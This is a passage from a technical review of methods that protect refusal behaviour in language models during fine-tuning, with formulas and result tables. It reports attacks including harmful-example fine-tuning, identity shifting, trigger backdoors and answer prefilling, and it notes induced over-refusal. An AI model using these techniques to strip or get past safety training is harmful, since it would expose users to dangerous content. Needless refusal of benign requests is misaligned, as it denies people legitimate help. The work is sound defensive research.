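The method changes the task loss itself instead of adding a separate penalty. It starts from the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the training token at position *t*:

$$\Delta_t = \ln p_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Δ is zero at the start of fine-tuning and becomes negative as the model learns to give the training token more probability than the aligned reference model does. The cross-entropy loss at this token, −ln p_θ, equals Δ − ln p_ref. Since ln p_ref doesn't change during training, standard fine-tuning minimizes Δ.

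To limit this, Qi and colleagues pass Δ through the softplus function, S(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), which is close to a straight line for large positive z and flattens towards zero for large negative z:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,S(\beta_t \Delta_t)\Big]$$

Each position has its own constant β. The factor 2/β gives the curve a slope of one at Δ = 0 for any β.

When β is small, βΔ stays near zero, where S(z) is approximately ln 2 + z/2. The loss at the token is then about (2/β) ln 2 + Δ. The first term is constant, so the model trains as it would on the ordinary cross-entropy loss, without the constraint.

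When β is large, the loss approaches 2 max(Δ, 0), which is positive only if the fine-tuned model gives the training token less probability than the aligned model did. Raising the probability above the aligned model's does not lower the loss further.

The gradient makes the effect easier to see. It equals the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a weight:

$$w_t = 2\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t) = \frac{2}{1 + \big(p_\theta / p_{\text{ref}}\big)^{\beta_t}}$$

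Here σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and both probabilities are those of the training token. Suppose the aligned model gave this token a probability of 0.01. The table shows how the weight changes with the fine-tuned model's probability for the same token.

| Probability now | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| 0.01 (start) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
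| 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.0008 |

At β = 0.1, a token whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.5 still trains at about four fifths of the normal rate. At β = 2, the same token has almost stopped training, and most of the slowdown happened before its probability reached 0.10.

The weight depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so the constraint acts mainly on tokens to which the aligned model assigned low probability. If the aligned model gave a token a probability of 0.5, the ratio cannot exceed 2, and even at β = 2 the weight cannot fall below 0.40. The constraint most slows the learning of tokens such as the first word of a direct answer, when the aligned model would likely have opened with "Sure".

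The weight is also always positive, so it can slow the rise in a training token's probability but can't reverse it. A KL penalty, by contrast, pulls the model back towards the reference once it has drifted. Like other anchors, the constraint has no effect at the first step, when the weight is one everywhere.

Qi and colleagues also derive the loss from reinforcement learning. They start from an objective that rewards good tokens and subtracts β times KL(fine-tuned‖aligned) at each position. The best possible model for that objective gives each token *v* a probability proportional to

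$$p_{\text{ref}}(v)\,e^{V(v)/\beta_t}$$

where V(v) is the reward to expect if the answer continues with *v*. Solving for V gives β times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a constant. The researchers then assume that the training token is better than what the aligned model would have produced on average, and use a sigmoid to turn the difference in V into a probability. The resulting expression contains a KL term that can't be negative. Dropping it leaves a lower bound, and maximising that bound is the same as minimising the loss above.

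This explains why β acts like a penalty strength for each position. But only the dropped KL term compared the models over the whole vocabulary, and the remaining loss depends only on the probabilities they give the training token. The paper proves that the large-β loss reaches its minimum only when the two distributions match, assuming that every token in the vocabulary can come next in the training data. In a real fine-tuning set, a given context usually has a single continuation. The loss then reaches zero once that token is at least as likely as it was before fine-tuning, regardless of how the model distributes the remaining probability.

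The objective adds little computation to fine-tuning. The aligned model's probabilities for the training tokens don't change, so one forward pass over the dataset before training can compute them all, with one number stored per token. On the three harmless datasets below, training took 5% to 7% longer than standard fine-tuning.

### Results on harmless data

The main experiments set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for tokens two to five and 0.1 for all later tokens. The paper doesn't say why the first token gets a looser setting than the next four. One plausible reason is that a task with direct answers has to change the first token most.

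Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT for three passes over each dataset and averaged the results of three runs. Attack success is again measured on HEx-PHI, with GPT-4 as judge. Task performance is scored by accuracy for GSM8K and by ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, for the other two datasets.

| Model and data | Attack success: before | Standard | Constrained | Task score: before | Standard | Constrained |
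|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Samsum | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama-2, SQL | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 |
| Gemma, Samsum | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 36.0 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemma, SQL | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 88.0 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| Gemma, GSM8K | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 28.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 |

Standard fine-tuning substantially damaged safety only in the first two rows. In both, the constraint prevented most of the damage and only slightly reduced task performance. On GSM8K, it lowered Llama-2's attack success rate by only 1.3 points and reduced the model's gain from fine-tuning by about a quarter. Gemma lost hardly any safety under standard fine-tuning, perhaps partly because its learning rate was a quarter of Llama's.

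In an ablation, the researchers repeated the Llama-2 runs with the same β at every position. The results give reason to doubt that the focus on the first tokens produced the gains on harmless data.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Standard | Tight on first five tokens | β = 0.1 everywhere | β = 0.5 everywhere | β = 2 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum, attack success | 23.4 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
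| Samsum, task score | 51.7 | 50.1 | 51.7 | 49.8 | 42.5 |
| SQL, attack success | 15.4 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| SQL, task score | 99.1 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 92.6 |
| GSM8K, attack success | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 41.7 | 37.4 | 39.4 | 34.8 | 2.1 |

With β = 0.1 everywhere, the loss is close to ordinary cross-entropy, but attack success after fine-tuning on Samsum and SQL was almost as low as with the tight setting, and task scores did not fall. The constrained runs also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. This warm-up alone reduced attack success after standard fine-tuning on Samsum to 3.8%, so it probably accounts for most of the reduction in the constrained runs. That fits the idea that the first few updates cause the loss of safety. It also means that the main results table overstates the constraint's own benefit on harmless data.

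The last column shows why a strong constraint can't cover the whole answer. With β = 2 on every token, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 2.1%, from 25.5% before fine-tuning. Slow learning doesn't explain the drop, because it would have left accuracy near 25.5%. Perhaps the model ended up partway between its old way of writing out a solution and the new one.

### Stress tests with harmful data

Focusing on the first tokens clearly matters when the training data are harmful. Qi and colleagues ran three attacks from the 2023 study. The first trains the model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The second, identity shifting, uses 100 examples that teach the model to call itself absolutely obedient and to open every answer with agreement. The third plants a backdoor by training on 100 harmful requests with refusals and another 100 with a three-word trigger and harmful answers. The table gives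 attack success on HEx-PHI in percent, again judged by GPT-4.

| Attack | Llama-2: standard | Constrained | β = 0.1 everywhere | Gemma: standard | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 86.2 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Identity shifting | 79.5 | 8.1 | 41.6 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9 | 10.9 | 74.4 | 82.3 | 1.9 |

The second and third columns differ only in how tightly they constrain the first five tokens. Attack success on the harmful examples is 4.6% with the tighter constraint and 86.2% with the looser one, which is strong evidence that the attack works by changing the opening of the answer. In a separate run of standard fine-tuning on the same 100 examples, attack success rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four steps and 87.9% after six, and the model's output distribution changed most at the earliest positions.

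These figures come from older models. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) and *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the objective on newer models with poisoned data. Both found it safer than standard fine-tuning but well behind the papers' own proposed methods.

### What the constraint leaves unprotected

The attacks test the constraint's direct effect on refusals, while the harmless datasets test an indirect one. When the training prompts are harmful requests, a harmful opening can become more likely only as the refusal becomes less likely, so slowing the first change also slows the second. When the prompts are conversations to summarise, the constraint slows the rise in probability of the summary's first words. Like a KL penalty on the training data, it never compares the fine-tuned and aligned models on a harmful request, so any benefit for refusals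 has to come through the shared weights. Tokens after the fifth are almost unconstrained, and the loss has no term to prevent training on them from weakening refusals through those same weights.

Like any anchor, the constraint also preserves the reference model's faults. In this case, the reference model often stops refusing once a few harmful tokens are in place, so anyone who can write the start of the answer, as many interfaces to open models allow, can still bypass its refusals. Lyu and colleagues argue that protecting the opening is not enough even in principle, because a model that has begun a refusal can still produce harmful content later in the answer.

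Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, raise a more practical problem. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled many responses to harmful requests from two models DeepSeek had trained to reason. The vast majority opened with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. The first five tokens of such a response don't contain the refusal, so holding them in place wouldn't directly preserve it.

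The first tokens are still important. In the same models, an internal signal linked to refusal drops sharply at the first generated token. Forcing the response to begin with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety", cut attack success on the StrongREJECT benchmark, with Llama Guard 3 as judge, from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model. The way these models normally open a response therefore weakens their safety, and an anchor that preserved that opening would preserve the weakness too.

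Other training methods deliberately move the decision later. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that first assesses the request and then commits to answering or refusing. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions is spread over the assessment and peaks near the token that states the decision. For a model like this, copying the five-token setting is less safe than repeating the measurement described at the start of this section, which compares the aligned model with an unaligned version at each position, and tightening β where the two differ. Tasks with very short answers also need care, because the published settings constrain every token of a one-word label.

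### Deepening the defence before fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues also tried to make the defence less shallow. They paired each of 256 harmful instructions with both a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had to refuse from the start. In the other half, it had to refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. For example, a response might begin with the first step of a bomb recipe and then switch to "I cannot fulfill your request." To keep the model useful, they mixed in Alpaca instructions paired with the original model's answers.

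The resulting model was much more resistant to attack. When its answer was made to begin with 5 harmful tokens, 2.8% of its answers were harmful, compared with 42.1% for the original model. With 40 tokens, the rates were 4.5% and 57.0%. An attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request succeeded 18.4% of the time on HEx-PHI, down from 36.5%. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, its score fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

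The researchers then fine-tuned this deepened model on the same data, with and without the constraint. All figures are attack success rates in percent on HEx-PHI, except in the accuracy row.

| Fine-tuning data | Original, standard | Original, constrained | Deepened, standard | Deepened, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| SQL | 15.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
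| GSM8K, accuracy | 41.7 | 37.4 | 42.0 | 36.9 |
| Harmful examples (stress test) | 88.9 | 4.6 | 55.2 | 5.2 |
| Identity shifting (stress test) | 79.5 | 8.1 | 53.9 | 3.0 |
| Backdoor, with trigger (stress test) | 90.9 | 10.9 | 80.0 | 12.7 |

They report no consistent gain from combining the two techniques. Compared with the constraint on the original model, the combination did better on identity shifting and slightly worse on the other two attacks. On harmless data, the combination gave the lowest rates, but the deepened model was already so safe under standard fine-tuning that the constraint could prevent little further harm. The constraint still lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about five points.

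When fine-tuned on harmless data, the deepened model with no constraint did about as well as the original model with the constraint, and it learned mathematics better. It is less certain that depth is the reason, because the deepened model had also received extra training on plain refusals, and the fine-tuning experiments don't separate the two effects. A developer who controls the model before anyone fine-tunes it has good reason to try deepening first. But a provider who accepts training data from strangers can't rely on deepening alone, since 100 harmful examples still broke the deepened model more than half the time.

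## Constraining only the words that carry refusals

The first-token constraint of Qi and colleagues protects whatever words open an answer and constrains everything after the fifth token only weakly. An alternative is to select by word instead of position, anchoring a short list of words that the aligned model uses when it refuses, wherever they occur, and training the rest of the vocabulary on the task loss alone.

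Tokens after the opening of an answer may also matter for safety. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared a fine-tuned model with its safe starting point and with a deliberately unsafe version, and found that some tokens from the middle and end of the training answers had also moved towards the unsafe model. But safety-related words account for only part of the difference between a safer and a less safe model. In *EOPSA* (2026), a distillation method for safety training, they made up 29% of the tokens on which teacher and student diverged and 48% of the total KL divergence.

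### How PACT chooses its words

Wang and colleagues propose a method called PACT in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*. To build its word list, they need the aligned model, the base model behind it and a set of harmful prompts. The aligned model answers each prompt, and both models then compute next-token probabilities along that answer by teacher forcing. Each token *v* in the vocabulary gets a score, the average gap between the two models:

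$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\,p_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big]$$

PACT keeps the 50 tokens with the highest scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the top ten are "I", "'m", the comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Most of these could appear in any answer. Because the score averages over all positions, words that are common in refusals tend to score higher than words that are rare but decisive.

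The researchers tested whether the 50 tokens matter by changing those tokens' logits while the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Change to the logits | 50 safety tokens | 50 random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Add 5 | 0.5 | 35.0 |
| Block the tokens entirely | 41.5 | 34.0 |

Adding 5 to a token's logit multiplies its odds relative to any unlisted token by about 150. Boosting refusal words this much is enough to make a base model safe, much as supplying "I cannot" was in experiments by Qi and colleagues. Blocking the words raised attack success by only 8 points, so the model usually avoided a harmful answer without them. Wang and colleagues conclude that safe behaviour depends strongly on these tokens, but the blocking result supports a weaker claim. That result also comes from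 a model without safety training, and the same test on the aligned model would be more informative.

### The penalty and its second reference

During fine-tuning, PACT computes a KL penalty over the 50 tokens alone, at every position of the training answer. It first multiplies the aligned model's probabilities by the scores and rescales them to add up to one:

$$q(v) = \frac{d(v)\,p_{\text{ref}}(v)}{\sum_{u \in S} d(u)\,p_{\text{ref}}(u)}$$

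S is the set of 50 tokens. The penalty is the divergence from *q* to the fine-tuned model's unweighted distribution over S. The main experiments use λ = 3.

Assuming that the code also rescales the fine-tuned model's probabilities to add up to one, PACT penalises even a model that hasn't drifted and, unlike a pure anchor, can make it favour refusal words more than the aligned model did. For example, suppose the list held only "I", with a score of 0.06, and "but", with a score of 0.02, and the aligned model gave each a probability of 0.3. The target would then be 0.75 for "I" and 0.25 for "but", while the unchanged model has 0.5 for each. The penalty would therefore start at 0.13 nats and push the model towards "I". This push may be why Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 9.5% to 0% after training on partly harmful data.

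Now suppose fine-tuning cuts each word's probability from 0.3 to 0.03. Their shares within the list stay at 0.5 each, so the penalty stays at 0.13. The formula controls how probability is divided among the refusal words, but not their total probability. In practice, PACT still kept the logits of the listed words much closer to their starting values than standard fine-tuning did, at least over the first four tokens of the answer.

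The other part of PACT deals with poisoned data. Once the aligned model has read the opening of a harmful training answer, it often stops refusing, so matching it gives little protection. PACT therefore runs the aligned model a second time on the answer tokens without the user's request, and mixes the logits of the two runs:

$$z_{\text{mix}} = (1-c)\,z_{\text{full}} + c\,z_{\text{answer only}}, \qquad c = \sigma\big(I_\theta - I_{\text{answer only}}\big)$$

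Here *I* is the fraction of the 50 words needed to cover 90% of the probability within the list. It is large when a model spreads its probability over many of the words, which the researchers take as a sign that the model is not clearly about to refuse. If the fine-tuned model spreads its probability more widely than the answer-only reference does, *c* rises and the answer-only run gets more weight. After a set number of tokens, *c* decays towards zero.

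The paper describes this as a gate that keeps the full-context reference when the data are harmless, but its formula lets the gate vary only a little. *I* lies between 0.02 and 1, so *c* stays between 0.27 and 0.73, and *c* is 0.5 when the two models are equally spread out. Early in an answer, the answer-only run therefore supplies roughly half the target whether or not the data are harmful.

### Which part does the work

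Wang and colleagues added the components one at a time in a stress test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 examples from AGNEWS, a news classification task, and 500 harmful examples. The table gives task accuracy and attack success in percent, with Llama Guard 3 as judge.

| Components, cumulative | Accuracy | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL over the full vocabulary | 89.3 | 36.7 | 35.0 | 73.0 |
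| Only the 50 tokens | 88.5 | 25.9 | 28.0 | 69.0 |
| Weights from the scores | 89.2 | 18.9 | 23.5 | 51.5 |
| Answer-only reference | 88.7 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Decay over later positions | 89.1 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 13.5 |

On HarmBench, attack success falls by 59.5 points from the first row of the ablation to the last. Restricting the penalty to 50 tokens, the idea that gives the method its name, lowers it by 4 points. The weights lower it by 17.5 and the answer-only reference by 41, while the decay raises it by 3. The most effective component therefore doesn't depend on choosing words, and could just as well be added to an ordinary KL penalty over the full vocabulary. The ablation doesn't include that combination, so it doesn't show how much the word list would add to it.

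The answer-only reference corrects a reference that harmful training answers have corrupted. Benign fine-tuning has no such answers, so there is no reason to expect the 41 points to carry over.

### Against the first-token constraint

The same paper re-tests the first-token constraint on three tasks, each with 10% harmful data. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 7.0% on HarmBench before fine-tuning.

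| Task | HarmBench: standard | First-token constraint | PACT | Accuracy: before | Standard | First-token constraint | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.5 | 80.0 | 29.5 | 56.6 | 81.7 | 56.0 | 80.9 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 95.0 | 45.5 | 20.5 | 87.2 | 95.9 | 92.3 | 92.8 |
| AGNEWS | 95.0 | 45.5 | 13.5 | 83.2 | 89.9 | 89.3 | 89.1 |

On GSM8K, the first-token constraint kept the model from learning the task at all, yet it stopped hardly any of the attack. One likely reason is that the attack used five times as many harmful examples as Qi and colleagues did. The constraint only slows the rise in probability of a harmful opening, so enough training will overcome it. The 80% is also the worst result across three benchmarks. On StrongREJECT, the same model scored nearly the same with the constraint (10.9%) as with PACT (9.3%).

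PACT's lead over other defences likewise depends on the benchmark. On Llama-3.1-8B with poisoned AGNEWS, it had the lowest HarmBench rate of four methods, at 1.0% against 9.0% to 13.5% for the others. But it had the highest StrongREJECT rate, at 2.6% against 1.0% to 1.6%. It took 1.6 times as long as standard fine-tuning and used 1.8 times as much memory.

The results without poisoned data are the relevant ones for benign fine-tuning. Attack success on HarmBench started at 7.0%. After training on AGNEWS alone, it was 8.0% with standard fine-tuning, 7.5% with the first-token constraint and 6.0% with PACT. Standard fine-tuning did almost no harm, so there was almost nothing to prevent. PACT also raised accuracy less, by 5.4 points compared with 7.7 for standard fine-tuning. PACT has not yet been tested on general instruction data such as Alpaca, which weakened refusals in every model that Cao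 and colleagues tested. In the training curves, the penalty stayed small on task examples and became large only on harmful ones. This helps the model learn the task, but it is unclear how much the penalty would protect refusals when every example is harmless.

### Safety token regularisation

Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, tested a simpler penalty on exactly that kind of data. They read the refusals of aligned models and picked three common words, "I", "cannot" and "can't". Their method, safety token regularisation, penalises the squared change in the logits of these words at every position:

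$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\ell^{\text{ref}}_{t,k} - \ell^{\theta}_{t,k}\big)^2$$

Here ℓ is the logit of listed word *k* at position *t*. The method needs no base model and no harmful prompts, and each training step took 1.34 times as long as a plain LoRA step.

The experiments used two Llama chat models, each trained for one pass over Alpaca with LoRA. A safety classifier then judged the models' answers to harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers at two LoRA ranks (the rank sets the size of the added matrices). SaLoRA, the strongest competing method in the comparison, restricts the LoRA update to protect safety.

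| Method | Llama-2-7B, rank 16 | Rank 32 | Llama-3.1-8B, rank 16 | Rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Plain LoRA | 23.7 | 31.7 | 13.8 | 14.5 |
| SaLoRA | 3.5 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Penalty on "I" | 2.9 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Penalty on "cannot" | 3.4 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

This is direct evidence on benign drift, and the effect is large. The constraint seems to impair learning only slightly. In a separate comparison with "I" as the only constrained word, doubling λ from 1 to 2 cut attack success from 2.9% to 0.6% and raised the loss on held-out task data from 0.80 to 0.81, compared with 0.79 for plain LoRA. But that comparison measured attack success by searching for refusal phrases, which favours a method that preserves them, so the classifier results in the table are safer to rely on.

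In a stress test on 100 harmful examples, plain LoRA raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 62.3%, while the penalty on either word kept it at 0%. The Llama-3 model's rate rose from 12.7% to 47.3% with plain LoRA. With the penalty, it was 13.5% for "I", 7.7% for "cannot" and 4.0% for both. Bach and Tran chose λ by validation and generally used larger values for risky data, so these results depend on someone knowing that the data are risky.

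A penalty on logits behaves differently from one on probabilities. Suppose the aligned model gives "I" a probability of 0.90, and fine-tuning raises every logit by 3 except that of "I". The probability of "I” falls to 0.31, yet the penalty is zero. If "I" is instead very unlikely at some position and its logit falls by 3, its probability hardly changes but the penalty is 9. The method is therefore active throughout ordinary training text, where a KL penalty on such changes would be close to zero. Like PACT, however, it doesn't directly compare refusal words with words that begin a compliant answer.

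*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does make this comparison. It measures the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure" at the start of the answer, and removes training examples that would lower this difference. An anchor could use the same difference as its target.

When Bach and Tran applied the penalty to randomly chosen tokens while training Llama-2 on Alpaca, the model was still safer than with plain LoRA. They say the mechanism is uncertain. One possible explanation is that logits are computed from the final hidden state, so holding any logit steady also holds that state steady in one direction. If so, the penalty works partly by limiting drift in general. This result and the 4 points in PACT's ablation suggest that the choice of words matters less than either paper's title implies.

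The penalty also made training more stable in general. On 15,000 commonsense reasoning examples at rank 64, average accuracy was 70.8% with the penalty and 54.8% with plain LoRA. At rank 16, where plain LoRA trained normally, the gap was one point.

Bach and Tran acknowledge that constraining tokens may not be enough for comprehensive safety. They also note that the fine-tuned model inherits the original's safety behaviour, which is a drawback for anyone who needs to add new safety rules.

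### Refusal wording differs between models and languages

A three-word list works only if the model refuses in those words. "I" is a good choice for the models in these experiments. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) collected answers to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. "I" opened the large majority of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and almost none of its compliant answers. The same was true of "I" and "As" together for Qwen3-8B, which often begins "As a language model".

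The wording of newer models' refusals is less predictable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the refusals of 16 models in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o often used a fixed template, while later models more often gave ethical reasons or offered an alternative. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the share of refusals containing an apology fell from over 90% in early 2024 to between 0% and 4% by early 2026. Wording can also vary with model size within a family. Qwen3-8B apologised in 14% of its refusals and Qwen3-32B in 61%. About a tenth of all refusals contained no direct statement of refusal. A list of refusal words built around "sorry" would therefore work for only some of these models.

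PACT deals with this by scoring the vocabulary separately for each model. The resulting lists differ. Gemma-2-9B's top ten include "purpose", "helpful" and an asterisk, and Llama-3.1-8B's include the marker that ends a turn. But all the words in the lists are English. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the usual first tokens of refusals in eight languages. Llama-3.1-8B opens with "I" in English, "Ich" in German and "私は" in Japanese, and Qwen2.5-7B opens its Korean refusals with the first syllable of an apology. An English list contains none of the non-English openings, so it would not directly protect against the loss of Korean refusals that Nikkumbh and colleagues observed.

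The same study found that different languages largely share the internal signal for refusal, even though the wording differs. Removing the refusal direction found with English prompts made the models comply in the other languages too. A penalty on hidden states might therefore cover several languages at once, whereas a word list needs entries for each.

Models refuse fewer harmful prompts in some languages, so anchoring has fewer refusals to preserve. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) found that four open models refused 83% to 100% of harmful prompts in English but only 5% to 60% in Somali. Anchoring those models to their original behaviour will not make their Somali answers safe.

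*Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) uses an English list of refusal phrases and suggests a practical fix, which is to collect a small set of the model's own refusals, extract their most frequent openings and keep those that predict a refusal. This is easy to repeat for each model and language.

### Refusal words without a refusal

A model can also keep its refusal words but use them on the wrong requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that adding the refusal direction to a model's hidden states made it decline to list the health benefits of yoga because the information "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds that such steering tends to produce refusals without changing the model's internal judgement of whether the request is harmful. A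 penalty that keeps refusal words probable could have the same effect, and the evaluations of PACT and safety token regularisation don't measure over-refusal.

A model may also begin to refuse and then comply. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on harmful examples and gave it 110 harmful requests. For 32 of them, the model assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to opening with a refusal, but 22 of those 32 answers went on to give harmful content. After harmful training, three models complied with about 97% of harmful requests, although their hidden states still separated harmful from harmless requests, as in the benign runs of Cao and colleagues. Protecting a few words is not enough on its own to keep a whole answer consistent with that distinction.

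PACT and safety token regularisation apply their penalties beyond the opening of the answer, so this result is weaker evidence against them than against anchoring the first token alone. But they apply those penalties along training answers, which in benign fine-tuning contain no refusals, so the penalties never cover the continuation of a refusal.

For benign instruction data, safety token regularisation is the better supported of the two methods and takes fewer resources to try. The words should come from the model's own refusals in every language it will serve. A second run with random words would show whether the chosen list adds anything. The safety test should include harmless requests and judge complete answers instead of searching for the words that the penalty protects.

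## Keeping the weights close to a safe checkpoint

Unlike the anchors described so far, which compare the two models' predictions, a proximal penalty compares their weights, so it needs no anchor prompts and no forward pass through the aligned reference model. The rationale is that the model's behaviour should barely change if its weights barely move. Later experiments have weakened this argument by showing that a small change in the weights can be enough to remove refusals.

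### How the penalty pulls

Let *w* stand for the trainable weights and *w*_c for a stored copy of them, the checkpoint. The penalty and its gradient are

$$L_{\text{prox}}(w) = \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|w - w_c\|^2, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{prox}}(w) = \rho\,(w - w_c)$$

The double bars mean straight-line distance, and ρ sets the penalty strength. The penalty pulls the weights towards the checkpoint, and this pull grows in proportion to their distance from it.

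Suppose the model had one weight, with the checkpoint at 0 and a task loss of (*a*/2)(*w* − 1)². The task alone would move the weight to 1, and *a* measures how sharply the loss rises away from that point. The two pulls balance when *a*(1 − *w*) = ρ*w*, which gives

$$w = \frac{a}{a+\rho}$$

With *a* = 1, the weight settles at 0.91 for ρ = 0.1, at 0.5 for ρ = 1 and at 0.09 for ρ = 10. With ρ = 1, a weight that matters more to the task (*a* = 10) settles at 0.91, and one that matters less (*a* = 0.1) settles at 0.09. These values don't depend on how much the weight matters to refusals.

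Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), an older method for reducing forgetting, penalizes the squared change in each weight in proportion to the weight's Fisher information. Fisher information estimates how sensitive the model's predictions on earlier data are to that weight. To protect refusals, a developer has to compute these estimates on safety data before fine-tuning starts.

### Lisa

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, built the best-known safety method around a proximal penalty. They had in mind companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, some of which may be harmful. The company keeps its own alignment data, which pair harmful requests with safe answers, and training alternates between the two datasets:

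$$w^{\text{align}}_{t+1}\ \text{minimises}\ \ f(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|w - w^{\text{user}}_{t}\|^2$$

$$w^{\text{user}}_{t+1}\ \text{minimises}\ \ h(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|w - w^{\text{align}}_{t+1}\|^2$$

Here *f* is the loss on the alignment data, *h* is the loss on the user's data, and the superscripts show which phase produced each set of weights. The alignment and user phases alternate. Each starts from the checkpoint the other last produced, and the penalty keeps the new weights close to that checkpoint. By default, a cycle has 100 alignment steps and 900 user steps, with ρ = 1. Because the checkpoint changes every cycle, no term limits the total distance from the original aligned model, so the method relies on the alignment data to keep the model safe.

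Huang and colleagues first tried alternating without the penalty. They aligned Llama-2-7B themselves and, as a stress test, fine-tuned it on film reviews (SST-2) with 10% harmful examples. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a moderation classifier flags. It was 37.3% when 900 of every 1,000 steps used alignment data, 46.0% with an even split, and 48.4% with only 100 alignment steps, close to the 51.6% of standard fine-tuning. Alignment steps take computing time, so the company would prefer the short alignment phase.

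When the alignment phase was short, the loss on the alignment data rose during training, and the weights kept moving a long way between the end of one phase and the end of the next. The researchers conjecture that this drift causes the instability. The instability may also be partly due to something simpler, which is that the alignment data get only a tenth of the training.

In the one-weight example, suppose the alignment data favour 0, the user's data favour 1, both losses have *a* = 1, and each phase runs until it settles. Without a penalty, the weight swings between 0 and 1. Training ends after a user phase, so the finished model sits at 1 and the alignment phases have no lasting effect. With ρ = 1, the weight eventually alternates between 0.33 and 0.67, and with ρ = 10 between 0.48 and 0.52, close to the combined loss's minimum at 0.5. A checkpoint fixed at 0 would have held the weight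 at 0.09 with ρ = 10, so a moving checkpoint allows a much stronger penalty without blocking the task, given enough cycles.

### What the convergence result covers

Huang and colleagues prove that the alternation settles if ρ is larger than *L*, the most that either loss's gradient can change per unit of distance. In that case each cycle lowers the quantity

$$f(w^{\text{align}}) + h(w^{\text{user}}) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|w^{\text{align}} - w^{\text{user}}\|^2$$

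by at least an amount proportional to the squared distance that the weights moved. The quantity has a lower bound, so the moves must shrink to zero. In the limit, the gradient of *f* at the end of the alignment phase and the gradient of *h* at the end of the user phase cancel out.

In this limit, the two gradients are evaluated at different sets of weights, so the limit is not necessarily a stationary point of the combined loss, although the paper describes it as one. The gap between the two sets of weights (0.33 and 0.67 in the example above) equals the gradient of *h* divided by ρ and closes only as ρ grows.

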